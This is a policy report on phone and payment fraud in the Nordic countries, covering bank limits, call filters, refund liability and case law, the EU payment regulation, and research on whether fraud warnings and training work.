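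Finance Sweden also sees more sophisticated fraudsters targeting companies and people such as accountants who can pay from several accounts. Companies have less legal protection than consumers, and some go bankrupt. The police counted 21 victims who lost more than SEK 1 million to a fake executive in 2025, up from four in 2023. The combined losses of such victims rose from SEK 19 million to 161 million, and much of the increase came from one victim who lost between 30 and 100 million. Fraudsters' total earnings from fake-executive fraud fell.

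Home visits have also become more common, and transfer limits don't protect jewellery kept at home. Police count at least some of these visits as vishing. Their definition includes calls in which the fraudster claims there have been robberies nearby and asks the victim to lay out jewellery, cash and bank cards for an officer to come and photograph. If police classify these cases correctly, the fall in vishing already accounts for some of the shift to home visits. Financial losses are a poor measure of the harm. Finans Norge describes Norwegian gangs that use false uniforms, threats and physical force, and sometimes hold victims in their homes.

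In Norway, card fraud has grown as banks have become better at stopping fraudulent transfers. Criminals also take over accounts by stealing phones or getting an eSIM (a SIM card in software form) in the victim's name. Others use new payment apps and phone wallets, some of which Norwegian banks think have poor protection against fraud. In Denmark, losses to "safe account" calls rose from DKK 9.7 million to DKK 17.4 million in the second half of 2025, according to Finansforbundet's *Scammers' favorite trick* (2026). A new safeguard was ready in June 2026 but had no launch date.

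These alternatives usually take criminals more effort than a short call. A romance fraud takes weeks of conversation and a home visit needs someone nearby, so forcing fraudsters to switch should reduce the number of people they can target. Software that holds long conversations would reduce this effect for romance and investment fraud but not for home visits.

The banks' second programme addresses the slower frauds. By the end of 2026, banks must warn customers about them, restrict the use of screen-sharing tools, and have procedures for talking to customers who may be victims. This is harder than setting a limit, because a romance victim may have promised to keep the relationship secret and often trusts the fraudster more than the bank. Fraudsters also first contact victims on social media, which banks don't control, and many victims are defrauded again. The police figures end in 2025, so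 they can't show whether the programme works.

### Call filters in Finland and Norway

Call filters act earlier than banks by reducing the number of scam calls that reach people. Fraudsters abroad often spoof domestic numbers. A phone company can catch many of these calls, because a call from abroad that shows a domestic number is suspicious unless the number's owner is travelling.

After Finland's rules against scam calls took effect, its phone companies blocked up to 200,000 of them a day at the peak, or about one for every 28 inhabitants. The number of potential victims protected may be much smaller, because a machine can redial immediately after a blocked call, so ten blocked calls may all have been aimed at one person.

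Finnish losses kept rising in 2025 with the rules in force, although banks stopped or recovered a larger share of the money than in 2024, according to Finance Finland's *Total value of attempted digital fraud climbed to €148 million*. If that share had stayed at its 2024 level, Finns would have lost about €87 million instead of €72.5 million. Losses might have been higher without the call filter, and filters don't stop fake advertisements or emails, so the rise doesn't show that the filter failed.

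Norway's phone companies launched a shared "digital shield" in November 2024 to block scam calls before they reach customers. According to Washinmura's 2026 story about Norwegian fraud, 8.4 million scams were blocked in one quarter, or about one and a half per inhabitant.

Norwegian fraud losses were above NOK 600 million in each half of 2024 and fell to NOK 404 million in the first half of 2025, the first full half-year with the shield, according to the regulator's statistics. This is the most encouraging Nordic result for call filters, but the banks had also strengthened their own defences over the same period.

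Banks saw more attempts, which suggests that their own measures caused much of the fall. If the shield had caused most of it, fewer customers should have been deceived into starting a payment, so attempts should have fallen too. However, the extra attempts could have come through channels the shield doesn't cover.

The dominant scam method in Sweden gets around call filters because criminals text victims and ask them to call a number, which leaves no incoming scam call to block. According to Finance Sweden's 2025 slides, fake text messages had become the most common way to reach victims, and spoofing was still possible after the 2024 rules. Finance Sweden has since announced a central register meant to make fraud by text message harder.

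Reports of phishing, smishing and vishing in Denmark fell from 14,925 in 2024 to 9,538 in 2025, according to NCIK, which warns against reading a steady trend into the year's figures. Phone companies paused a shield against fraudulent texts in October 2025, so late in the year that the effect of the pause may barely show in the 2025 figure.

Switzerland has the clearest before-and-after result for a telecom rule. In July 2026, reports of fraudulent calls impersonating public authorities fell by more than 75% after the country extended its caller ID rules to foreign calls that use spoofed Swiss numbers, according to the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre's *Mandatory caller ID is proving effective* (2026). However, the figure covers one month and counts reports rather than losses, and fraudsters had had little time to find another method.

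### Why Norwegian banks think losses fell

Finans Norge, which represents Norwegian banks, credits the fall in losses in 2025 to more accurate transaction monitoring, stronger mobile and online banking, the digital shield, and wider use of the BankID app. It reports that banks kept NOK 1.5 billion from reaching criminals. If that figure covers the first half of 2025, as the loss figure beside it does, banks stopped almost four of every five kroner that fraudsters tried to take.

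The banks' joint handbook from 2024 contains six kinds of tool, and each bank chooses among them according to its own risks:

- alerts about suspicious activity on the account
- clearer information about what the customer is approving
- delays that give the bank and the customer more time
- extra confirmation of the customer's identity or intentions before risky actions
- monitoring systems that can block payments
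- reminders to review security settings

Finans Norge planned a spring 2026 survey of how banks were using the handbook. Until such results are public, outsiders can't run the best available test of what works, which is to compare banks that adopted a tool early with those that waited.

Fraudsters are adapting to the monitoring. In some "safe account" scams, the victim first moves the money to a new account in their own name, which looks harmless, and only then sends it to the criminal. A bank that checks each transfer separately may miss the fraud, so its system has to connect the two payments.

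### Which measures would survive a perfect voice clone?

A perfect voice clone would make the caller more believable, but the money would still have to move from the victim's account to one the criminal can use. Measures that act on the payment should therefore keep working, while those that rely on the victim's doubts would become less effective.

| Measure | Would it still work? | Main weakness |
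|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on payments | Yes, whatever the customer believes | The customer may raise it, or pay repeatedly over many days |
| Delay | Yes, because the lie has to survive until the payment leaves | Long frauds can wait |
| Approval by a second person | Mostly, because the criminal has to deceive two people | The same cloned boss can call both |
| Monitoring of payments | Mostly, because a voice doesn't change the payee or the amount | New mule accounts and transfers through the victim's own accounts |
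| Blocking of spoofed calls | Partly, because the filter ignores the voice | Calls from real domestic numbers, apps, and texts that ask the victim to call |
| Warnings in the bank's app | Less well | The victim may believe the voice over the screen |

Swedish banks' limits leave considerable room for successful fraud to increase before criminals earn as much as they did in 2022. Criminals made about SEK 95,000 per completed vishing offence that year and about 39,500 in 2025, so they would need 2.4 times as many successes to match their 2022 earnings. Better voices alone might not achieve that, since the best AI callers in experiments were about as persuasive as human ones. Many more calls could, and filters would help most against those.

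Second approval needs more care in companies, where cloned voices are most likely to be useful to fraudsters. Two signatures add little protection if an employee and a finance manager both take a call from the same fake chief executive. The second person should check the request through a separate channel, for example by calling the executive on a number the company already has, and should compare the payee's account with earlier invoices.

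## Who pays when a customer is tricked?

A bank usually has to refund money that a criminal takes using a stolen login, but a customer who is tricked into sending the money usually bears the loss. As criminals shift from stealing logins to persuading customers, more victims end up without a refund.

### Why an eID signature blurs the line

Sweden, Denmark and Norway base their payment rules on the EU's 2015 payment services directive, which Norway follows as a member of the European Economic Area. A bank must refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise, except for a limited share that the customer may have to bear. The customer is normally responsible for a payment they consented to, even if someone lied about its purpose.

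An eID makes it hard to establish afterwards whether a customer consented to a payment. The signature shows which BankID approved it, but not who held the phone or what that person thought was happening. A customer may read out codes that a caller then uses, or press "approve" believing that this will stop a theft. The bank's records can look the same in both cases, and also when the customer understood what the payment was.

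The table shows the most a consumer has to pay when the payment counts as unauthorised. The Norwegian amounts come from *Informasjonsbrosjyre for deg som er utsatt for ID-svindel*, a guide by student legal advisers.

| | Ordinary carelessness | Gross negligence | When the customer bears the whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | NOK 450 | NOK 12,000 | The customer broke the security rules intentionally |
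| Sweden | SEK 400 | SEK 12,000 | The customer's conduct was particularly reprehensible |
| Denmark | DKK 375 | DKK 8,000 | The customer gave the code to the fraudster and realised, or should have realised, the risk of misuse |

The caps for gross negligence are all a little over €1,000. The directive describes gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a code next to the card where others can easily recognise it. But in 2004 Norway's Supreme Court found that writing down and keeping a PIN code wasn't gross negligence, even though it broke the terms of the agreement.

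The cap helps people with large losses far more than people with small ones. In *Avgjørelse FinKN 2026-450* (2026), decided by Finansklagenemnda, the Norwegian complaints board for banking, a customer had followed an emailed link to a fake road-toll site and entered card and BankID details. The fraudster took NOK 13,718. A divided board found the customer grossly negligent, so the customer bore NOK 12,000, or 87% of the loss. The average loss to fake police officers and bank employees is about NOK 200,000, according to Økokrim's *Bedragere som utgir seg for å være politi- eller bankansatt*, and NOK 12,000 is 6% of that.

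### The case that settled the Norwegian rule

In May 2020 a man who said he was from Sparebank 1 rang a woman in her seventies and asked whether she had applied for a loan. She hadn't, so he passed her to a "colleague" who offered to delete the application. Over 16 minutes she gave this second man her BankID password and read out nine codes. The fraudsters changed her phone number in the online bank, raised her transfer limit to NOK 400,000 and made four payments. The bank stopped part of the money, leaving a loss of NOK 153,240.

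The bank refused to refund the customer because the BankID agreement forbids revealing codes to anyone, including the bank and the police. The complaints board found that she owed only NOK 12,000, but the bank wouldn't follow the decision. She lost in the district court, won on appeal, and won again in the Supreme Court (Høgsterett, *HR-2022-1752-A*, 2022).

Both sides agreed that she had been at least grossly negligent, so the dispute was about whether she had acted intentionally. The bank argued that she had handed over the codes deliberately, and that customers would have no reason to read their agreements if ignorance excused them. The court held that customers act intentionally only if they know they are breaking the rules. She thought she was talking to her bank and didn't know that the ban on sharing codes covered the bank too. The court also noted that banks and society benefit when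 people use electronic payments, and that a bank can spread its losses over all its customers. The bank had to pay about NOK 1.4 million towards the other side's legal costs, ten times the sum in dispute.

Norway's newer Financial Contracts Act, passed in 2020, is even stricter on banks. The customer must have understood that breaking the rules created an obvious danger of misuse. Sweden's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2022 for a customer who gave security codes to a phone fraudster. It found the customer grossly negligent but not particularly reprehensible, so the SEK 12,000 cap applied. Danish customers are less protected, because the bank can argue that they should have realised the danger, whereas Norway's court asked what the woman actually knew.

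### A family that got NOK 600,000 back

Helle Jacobsen's mother was over 80 and nearly blind when fraudsters took NOK 600,000 (about €52,000) from her. She was used to managing on her own and using digital services. *Svindel* (Jakobsen, 2026) describes how a caller claiming to be from the police told her of suspicious activity on her account and said the police were already in touch with her bank. A second man then rang, claiming to be from the bank, and mentioned her conversation with the police, so each caller seemed to confirm the other. They spoke refined, old-fashioned Norwegian and got hold of her password and BankID.

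The bank repaid everything within a day. Under Norwegian law, a bank must refund a disputed payment by the next working day and argue about liability afterwards, since customers still need money for food and bills during the dispute. It can withhold the refund if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud, but it must then take the case to a court or the complaints board within four weeks. *Orientering til bankene* (2022), a letter from the consumer authority Forbrukertilsynet, reminded banks of these duties after an inspection of how they handled such claims.

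The daughter says her mother got all her money back but did not regain her sense of security, and felt old for the first time.

A researcher in Jakobsen's article thinks repayment would have been harder to get if the fraudsters had used the newest method, probably because it matters who makes the payment. These callers obtained the mother's BankID, which makes the payments look unauthorised. In "safe account" scams, which Norwegian banks now consider among the most serious, the customer makes the transfer herself, so the bank can argue that she consented.

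### When a signature isn't consent

DNB gave the same reply in another case. In August 2023 a man claiming to be from Kripos told an elderly woman that someone had stolen her BankID and that she had to move her savings to a safe account. She made three transfers totalling NOK 400,000 over two and a half hours, typing the amounts and the account number herself and signing with BankID. Then she talked to her daughter and realised what had happened. The bank recovered almost nothing and refused to refund her.

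In Finansklagenemnda's *Avgjørelse FinKN 2024-309* (2024), the complaints board decided by three votes to two that the bank DNB had to cover a customer's loss. The majority, made up of the chair and the two consumer representatives, accepted that she had approved the transfers in the agreed way. But they thought, with some doubt, that her consent wasn't valid, because she believed she was moving her money to safety rather than paying anyone. The fraudster had apparently told her that the new account was in her own name. In the majority's view, consent is valid when someone pays a romance fraudster or a fake shop, because they know the money is going to another person.

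The two industry representatives replied that the law requires consent only to an exact amount and a particular recipient, and that she had consented to both. A customer who mistypes an account number can't blame the bank, and they saw no reason to treat a number supplied by a fraudster differently. They also argued that the EU's draft payment regulation, which proposed to make banks liable for some payments that customers approve, would not need to do so if such payments were already unauthorised.

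The minority's reading of the law is simpler. The majority's starts from a fairer position, since the woman who signed under deception had understood no more than the one who read out her codes. But it has the odd result that the woman who signed paid nothing, because her consent was invalid, while the more familiar kind of victim, who gives away codes, pays a NOK 12,000 share.

A third type of case involves remote control. In Finansklagenemnda's *Avgjørelse FinKN 2023-425* (2023), a fraudster used the program AnyDesk to make a payment of NOK 440,000 that had been approved with BankID. The bank considered this consent. The board disagreed, again with a dissent, and limited the customer's share to NOK 12,000.

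### How far a bank must go to stop a willing customer

Investment fraud is a harder case, because victims know they are paying and often argue with anyone who tries to stop them. In Finansklagenemnda's *Avgjørelse FinKN 2026-5* (2026), a Nordea customer paid a woman who had promised to recover his earlier investment gains. She edited his messages to the bank before he sent them. When Nordea asked about a payment to the Seychelles, he insisted he was acting alone. The bank warned him, he accepted the risk, and the payment went through.

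A week later Nordea cancelled another payment because it believed he was a victim who wouldn't admit it. The next day he resumed sending money to a woman in Norway, a go-between whom the same fraudsters had deceived. She received about NOK 1.29 million over the next six weeks. When the bank blocked his account, he wrote, "If I have been tricked, surely that's my business?"

The customer accepted that he had authorised the payments and based his complaint mainly on the bank's duty to look after its customers. He argued that his replies showed signs of manipulation, and that Nordea had let two more transfers through around the time it told him he was probably a victim. Nordea answered that it had stopped payments, asked questions and blocked services, and that the rest was his choice. The board upheld part of his claim, with a dissent. Banks therefore can't rely entirely on a customer's signed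 assurance once they have good reason to think a fraudster is behind it.

### Lending a BankID to someone close

People close to a customer can also misuse their eID. In a 2025 survey, 23% of Norwegians said they had used someone else's BankID in the past year (Jakobsen, 2026, *For noen går det skikkelig galt når de gir andre tilgang*). Most of them were probably helping a parent or spouse. The law professor Marte Eidsand Kjørven says most people can trust those closest to them, but fears that customers whose trust is misplaced may now owe damages.

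The Supreme Court of Norway's *Liability for misuse of BankID* (2026) concerns a man who gave his partner his code device, password and identity number, although he knew about her gambling and money problems. She took out consumer loans in his name, and the court made him liable for the lender's losses. The 2020 act limits such liability, but the loans predated it. The court applied a strict standard of care and cited the need to maintain trust in eIDs.

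The two Supreme Court judgments are consistent, since the woman in 2022 believed she was dealing with the bank, while the man in 2026 knew he was giving his eID to someone else. But neither covers people who have no real choice. Jakobsen also describes a woman whose violent husband threatened her until she gave him her BankID, which he used to take out credit in her name.

### The EU's new payment regulation

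EU negotiators agreed on a Payment Services Regulation on 27 November 2025, according to DLA Piper's *PSD3 and PSR* (2026). It will apply directly in all member states instead of through national laws. The main changes for fraud victims are these:

- Banks must refund the full loss when a fraudster has posed as bank staff, provided the customer tells both the police and the bank, as RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users* explains.
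- A payment that a fraudster starts or alters counts as unauthorised, according to Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough*.
- The firm that receives a suspicious payment must freeze it, and PwC Legal (2026) reports that the payer's and the payee's firms must both monitor transactions.
- Banks must offer tools for blocking payments alongside the spending limits and cooling-off periods.

The refund right covers the kind of fraud alleged in Copenhagen, in which the caller posed as the victims' bank. It might not help the woman who paid a fake Kripos officer, because he didn't claim to work for her bank. If Norwegian boards read the new rules as the minority did, she would be worse off than under the decision she won. The right also wouldn't cover an employee who pays after a call in the chief executive's cloned voice.

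The regulation won't help anyone soon. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, report that the Council and the Parliament's economic committee endorsed the final text in the spring. A vote of the full Parliament and formal adoption remained, and they expected publication in the second half of 2026. Most of the rules apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, and checks that the payee's name matches the account start after 27 months, according to Finologee. If the regulation were published at the very end of 2026, the main rules would apply from about October 2028.

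### Britain refunds most tricked customers

Since October 2024, payment firms in the United Kingdom have had to refund consumers who were tricked into sending money by domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The rule covers romance and investment fraud as well as fake bank staff. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, which gives the receiving firm a reason to look for mule accounts. Firms can deduct up to £100 and refuse claims from customers who were grossly negligent, but neither exception applies to vulnerable people.

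In the rule's first three months, victims got back 86% of the money lost in cases it covered, compared with roughly two thirds of such losses in 2023, when refunds were largely voluntary. The rule's effect on fraud is less clear. British banks recorded about a fifth fewer cases of authorised payment fraud in 2024, but the rule applied only in the last quarter. In the first half of 2025 the number of cases fell again, but the money lost rose by 12%.

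If Nordic countries copied the British rule, it would protect fewer people than these figures suggest. The rule excludes transfers abroad, which made up more than half of the value of Norwegian transfer fraud in early 2024.

### Careful banks or careless customers?

The argument for making banks pay is that they can do more than customers to prevent fraud. A customer meets a convincing caller perhaps once in a lifetime, while a bank sees thousands of frauds and controls payment limits, delays and monitoring. If the bank bears the loss, each fraud it prevents saves it money.

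There is little evidence that liability works this way in the Nordic countries. Norwegian banks have clearly been liable for most BankID theft since September 2022, yet total losses kept rising until the first half of 2024. They fell only after banks had agreed on their joint handbook and phone companies had started blocking calls. Liability may have encouraged the handbook, but nobody has shown that it did. Swedish banks limited and delayed payments that customers approve themselves, even though they wouldn't have had to refund many of them. Bad publicity and government pressure therefore probably mattered too.

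Banks object that generous refunds make customers careless and invite staged claims. Finans Norge reports that "friendly" fraud, in which people report their own legitimate payments as unauthorised, is increasing because consumer rights are strong and people see little risk of being caught. It gives no figures, and banks have an interest in the conclusion. The British data are also evidence against a large effect. If refunds had made people careless or tempted them to invent losses, reported cases should have risen, especially since refunds also gave genuine victims a reason to come forward.

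Carelessness explains bank impersonation even less well, because the victims believe they are protecting their money. It is a more plausible explanation for investment fraud, where a promised refund could make a doubtful offer seem risk-free. This is a reasonable argument for continuing to make customers bear part of the loss from investment fraud, and for refunding victims of fake bank calls in full.

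Stronger duties to stop payments also burden honest customers, whose payments will sometimes look suspicious. Finance Sweden lists declined transactions among the common causes of conflict between customers and staff. The Nordea customer wrote repeatedly, with growing irritation, to defend payments that were fraudulent, and many other customers would have written much the same about legitimate ones.

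### Phone companies and platforms

Victims claim refunds from their banks, although phone companies carry the calls and social media companies show the fake advertisements. Finans Norge describes the Norwegian phone companies' digital shield as a contribution to a shared defence, but the phone companies don't owe victims a refund when a scam call gets through. The British rule doesn't cover phone or social media companies either.

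The EU regulation changes this for platforms, which become liable if they fail to remove fraudulent content after being notified of it. René Repasi, who negotiated for the Parliament, called this a win in TechRadar's *EU clamps down on online fraud and hidden fees*. The rule should help most with fake investment advertisements, which stay online long enough for a bank to report them. It does much less about fraud in a private chat, which nobody outside the chat can report until the victim recognizes it. Neither change helps someone who sends money after a phone call in a grandchild's cloned voice, because the caller didn't pose as the bank and no platform was involved.

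## Would it help to make people more suspicious?

General warnings about fraud have had little measurable effect in Sweden and Denmark, and in experiments they make people reject genuine messages along with fake ones. Narrower rules, such as calling the bank back on a number you already have, don't require people to trust strangers less. But these rules only work if people remember them during the call, and there is little evidence on how many do.

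### A postcard to everyone over 70

In February and March 2023, the Swedish police sent a postcard, *Protect yourself against scam calls*, to all 1.2 million households with a resident aged 70 or over. That age group made up the largest share of phone fraud victims, according to a pre-campaign memo (Swedish Police, 2023). The police believed that people resist a fraudulent caller better if they have prepared for the call. They asked recipients to keep the card on the fridge or near the phone. Under the heading "Don't trust the caller", they warned that a fraudster may sound believable, know personal details and claim that a relative is in trouble. They also used posters, newspaper advertisements and social media.

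Jakobsson and Gerell (2024), in *Evaluating the impact of an informational postcard campaign on telephone scams*, compared people aged 70 to 74, who should have received the card, with people aged 65 to 69, most of whom should not have. They counted how many people in each group appeared in police reports each week from January 2019 to July 2023 as victims of romance fraud, investment fraud, callers posing as authorities or similar deceptions. The two groups' numbers had moved together for years, so if the card worked, the older group's number should have dropped relative to the younger group's.

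The campaign had no detectable effect on the number of victims. Reports peaked in early 2023 and then fell in both groups, slightly more among those who hadn't received a card. The older group had about ten more victims a week than the younger one before the campaign, and about eleven more afterwards. That change is too small to distinguish from chance, and the data are compatible with an effect anywhere from two or three fewer victims a week to nearly five more. Because couples often include one person on each side of the age limit, Jakobsson and Gerell repeated the comparison without people aged 68 to 71, and again found no effect. A few of their other calculations found an effect, but most did not.

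The study measures what the postcard added to the rest of the campaign. The comparison would miss any benefit from the newspaper advertisements that was equal across all ages. The study also leaves out people over 74, although some scam callers seek out the very old.

Jakobsson and Gerell also point out that a warning may lead more victims to go to the police, which would hide a fall in fraud. This could matter a great deal, because only 15% of online fraud victims in a survey by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) had told the police. If a campaign raised that share to 18%, reports would stay level even if the number of victims fell by a sixth. The police estimate of phone fraudsters' earnings rose in 2023, but it also covers only reported crimes.

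### A warning from the bank

A Danish bank's warning to its customers was no more successful. In September 2020 Spar Nord, which has about 5% of the Danish market, sent customers over 40 a message through its online bank, advising them to hang up and ring the bank if a caller asked for their identity number or the code to NemID, the predecessor of MitID. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) compared all 247 customers known to have been defrauded in the six months before and after the message with 1,200 other customers. It tested whether fraud fell among customers who received the message relative to those who didn't, and separately compared customers just above and just below 40.

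Neither method showed a significant effect. The second comparison included only 37 fraud victims, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Customers may also have ignored the message, and there is no evidence of how many read it.

One of the bank's fraud experts told Jensen and colleagues that most campaigns warn people not to trust callers from the police or a bank, and that "there is something weird about the police or a bank promoting that message". People who trust their bank are the most likely to follow its warnings, and they may also be the most likely to obey a caller who claims to work there.

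Personal warnings have done better. Jensen and colleagues describe an American experiment in which volunteers rang people whose names were on fraudsters' call lists. The volunteers warned some of them about telephone fraud and asked others about television. Within five days a caller tried a fraudulent sales pitch on both groups, and the warned group was significantly less likely to fall for it. But it is much harder for a police force to speak to a million people than to send them postcards.

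### Fake executives in Denmark and Iceland

The Nordic police's one apparent success is with campaigns against CEO fraud, in which scammers impersonate executives. Økokrim and its partners contrast these campaigns with the Swedish postcards, which they report had a "very low" effect. In Denmark, reports of CEO fraud declined after NCIK worked with national organisations on posters and other guidance in the summer of 2023. Iceland also saw a decrease after a campaign.

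This is weak evidence. The police give no figures and do not compare the companies they reached with others. Campaigns also tend to start when a problem is unusually bad, so some improvement would often follow anyway. A fall in reports does not necessarily mean smaller losses, because a few large cases can dominate the total, as happened in Sweden in 2025. Økokrim and its partners acknowledge that it is hard to credit a fall in crime to a campaign alone.

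A campaign to make companies more suspicious might work, because a company can turn the advice into a payment procedure that only the staff who handle payments have to learn. A pensioner has to remember the advice without help, perhaps years later, while a caller is talking. Campaigns against investment fraud seem to have had little effect. The police link this to victims often making the first contact themselves because they want to make money.

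### Training often trades one mistake for another

Trials of fraud training usually measure whether people recognise scams. The more useful ones also include genuine messages, because otherwise someone who calls everything a scam would get a perfect score.

In *Spot the Scam*, Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) showed 214 Americans 24 emails, half of them scams. About half of the participants were students, and the rest were aged 54 to 81. One group then read a list of typical warning signs, such as urgency or a wrong sender address. Another read the list and practised by clicking on the signs in three scam emails. A control group received no advice. Everyone then judged 24 new emails.

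Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023) ran a similar study, *Can you spot a scam?*, with 1,000 Kenyans and real text messages. Half of the participants saw five common tips from banks and phone companies between two rounds of messages. The table compares people who received advice with those who didn't.

| Type of advice | Scams recognised, without and with advice | Genuine messages accepted, without and with advice |
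|---|---|---|
| List of warning signs, Alberts and colleagues | 67%, 80% | 63%, 54% |
| List and practice, Alberts and colleagues | 67%, 81% | 63%, 46% |
| Tips, Kubilay and colleagues | 69%, 77% | 71%, 62% |

In all three cases, the advice made people more cautious without making them better at telling the two kinds of message apart. The Americans who had practised judged 64% of the emails correctly overall, compared with 65% in the control group. The Kenyans who received tips also became more confident in their answers. Paying people for correct answers made no difference, so lack of effort was probably not the problem.

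The companies that send the genuine messages are partly to blame. Two of the four official messages in the Kenyan study contained a feature the tips warned about, such as a shortened link. The tips made people significantly worse at recognising those two, but not the other two. If banks stopped sending messages that look like scams, the same advice might help people catch more fraud without making them much worse at recognising genuine messages.

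Excessive caution may also wear off. In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) tested a 15-minute game on 3,000 people in India. Players met simulated scams and learned to recognise techniques such as false urgency and appeals to authority. The game improved their ability to spot scams more than awareness videos did. Immediately afterwards, players were also more sceptical of genuine cashback offers and discounts, but 21 days later this scepticism had gone while the improvement in spotting scams remained. A third group played an unrelated game but doesn't seem to have taken the later test, so some of the apparently lasting improvement could come from taking the test repeatedly.

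A warning's effect can also be too weak to last through the conversation that follows. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), 60 people followed the script of a voice-phishing scam, and half of them received a single warning. The warned group was only slightly more suspicious, and the difference could easily be chance. But in the experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues, the warning described the call people were about to receive. Those who had heard that criminals were phoning their invented company were much less likely to give information away.

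Even suspicion that lasts may not be enough. Chanenson, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately*, analysed 405 Reddit posts by people seeking help with scams. They found that scammers exploited five kinds of motive: fear, guilt and the wish to do good, trust, hope, and the need to belong. The title quotes someone who noticed that something was wrong but went ahead because they needed work, and teaching them to be more suspicious would not have changed that need.

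### What the extra caution costs

Whether more caution does more good than harm depends on how rare fraud is. Suppose customers receive 10,000 calls from people who say they work for a bank, and 100 of the callers are fraudsters. If customers judge the calls as well as the Americans judged their emails, they recognise 67% of the fake calls without training and 81% after practising. They also reject 37% of the genuine calls without training and 54% after practising.

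| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Fake calls believed, out of 100 | 33 | 19 |
| Genuine calls rejected, out of 9,900 | 3,663 | 5,346 |

Training prevents 14 frauds and makes customers reject 1,683 more genuine calls, or 120 for each fraud prevented. If each fraud costs SEK 39,500, the Swedish average for completed phone fraud in 2025, the training is worthwhile as long as an extra rejection costs less than about SEK 330 (€29). If only one call in 1,000 were fake, the limit would be about SEK 33. Real customers surely reject far fewer genuine calls than this, but the rarer fraud is, the more genuine calls people reject out of general suspicion for each fraud they avoid.

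The harm from rejecting a genuine call from the bank depends on what the customer does next. Ringing the bank back takes a few minutes, but ignoring the call could lose the customer money, because the bank may be trying to stop a theft. Økokrim and its partners describe banks whose systems flag suspicious payments, after which an employee has to contact the customer. A customer who has learned never to believe such calls may miss a genuine warning.

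Fear of fraud also keeps people away from useful services. In *Eldre og digital svindel* (2025), a Norwegian Computing Center report on older Norwegians, 54% of respondents said fear of digital fraud made them less active online, and another 40% were a little afraid. 9% had experienced card fraud and 8% identity theft, so many more people seem to have cut back than have been victims of either.

Suspicion can also weaken competition. *The ripples of scams*, an analysis by Strange, Leader and Niblett for the British consumer organisation Which?, found that 73% of people with experience of scams choose familiar companies because of it. Honest small firms lose customers as a result. Butler and colleagues found that trusting too little usually lowered a person's income more than trusting too much.

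### Rules that don't depend on judging the caller

With a simple rule for what to do, a customer doesn't have to decide whether a caller is honest. *Warning about fake telephone calls* (2019), from the Swedish theft-prevention association Stöldskyddsföreningen, passed on police advice that people should never use BankID at the request of someone who contacts them. It advised anyone who feels unsure to hang up, or to ask to return the call on a number they already have.

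Such rules avoid the trade-off in the example because they rely on something genuine callers shouldn't do. If no bank ever calls a customer and asks for a BankID approval, refusing every such request stops the fraud without rejecting any genuine callers. The rule also works against a perfect voice clone, and customers can follow it while still believing that most people are honest. But every exception weakens it. If one bank calls its customers and asks them to identify themselves, they learn that the request is normal.

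The wording of the rule has to cover callers who claim to be from the bank. The woman in the 2022 Norwegian Supreme Court case didn't know that the ban on sharing codes applied to her own bank. "Ring back" also has to mean ringing a number the customer already has, because scam texts often supply a false one.

On a newer postcard, *Tillsammans stoppar vi bedragarna* ("Together we stop the fraudsters"), the Swedish Police also try to make hanging up easier. They suggest preparing a phrase for ending the call and add that there is no need to be polite. This advice may be useful in countries where people expect strangers to mean well, since some people probably stay on the line to avoid being rude.

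There is less evidence that people follow these rules. The Danish bank's message included advice to hang up and ring back, but it had no measurable effect, so publishing a good rule once is evidently not enough. In another experiment reviewed by Jensen and colleagues, volunteers rang 895 earlier fraud victims and warned some of them about a particular kind of fraud. When a caller tried that fraud two or four weeks later, those people were more likely to refuse outright than people who had been warned about a different fraud. The effect of the specific warning faded over time, but the effect of the other warning did not.

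Reminders seem to help. A third study in the same review found that a short video or text about investment fraud made people less interested in fraudulent offers, and that the effect lasted at least six months if they got a reminder after three months. A bank could put such reminders in the app its customers already use. It could also build the rule into the login, as Swedish BankID and MitID partly do with QR codes, so that customers don't have to remember it.

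A family code word is the equivalent defence against a cloned voice. Relatives agree on a word in advance, and anyone who rings in an emergency has to give it. Nobody seems to have measured how many families have a code word or whether they would remember to ask for it, and a parent who hears a child crying may forget. A code word also gives no protection against a fake bank employee.

Talking to someone before paying may be the most practical rule for long frauds, which give the victim time to think. In most of Jensen and colleagues' calculations, customers with a partner were less likely to be victims. They suggest that people may discuss a payment at home first, though single people could also be more exposed for other reasons, such as using dating apps.

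### Has fraud made Nordic people less trusting?

Fraud could eventually reduce the trust that police think it exploits. The best-known evidence comes from the United States, where the fund manager Bernard Madoff paid earlier investors with later investors' money until his scheme collapsed in December 2008. In *Trust Busting* (2018), Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker compared communities by their exposure to the fraud. Residents of the more exposed communities withdrew money from investment advisers, including those with no connection to Madoff, and put more into banks. Kubilay and colleagues cite this work as evidence that fraud erodes trust in financial services.

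The investors lost confidence in one kind of institution and moved their money to another that felt safer. British consumers who retreat to familiar companies are doing much the same. In the Nordic countries this reaction could even help criminals, because fraudulent callers pretend to be from the familiar bank.

Some victims become more wary. In FRA's survey, 34% of online fraud victims had changed their behaviour online and 28% reported a loss of trust. These answers don't show whether the victims now think worse of strangers in general or only of online sellers, and the effect on a whole country depends on how many victims there are. In 2025, 16% of Swedes told YouGov about recent fraud in their family. If 28% of them stopped trusting strangers altogether, the national share of trusting people would fall by four or five percentage points in a year.

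In Pew's surveys, Swedes became more trusting between 2020 and 2025, a period that included a steep rise in fraud. Trust might have risen even more without the fraud, and it could have dipped between the two surveys. But if fraud does lower generalised trust in Sweden, the effect is small enough for other changes to outweigh it.

Most people in Verian's survey nevertheless thought that trust in their country had weakened. News about fraud could contribute to that impression, but so could politics, crime or the war in Ukraine, and the survey doesn't separate these possible causes. Trust in unexpected phone calls would be the most relevant measure, and it may well have fallen while trust in people held up, but none of the long-running trust surveys covers it.
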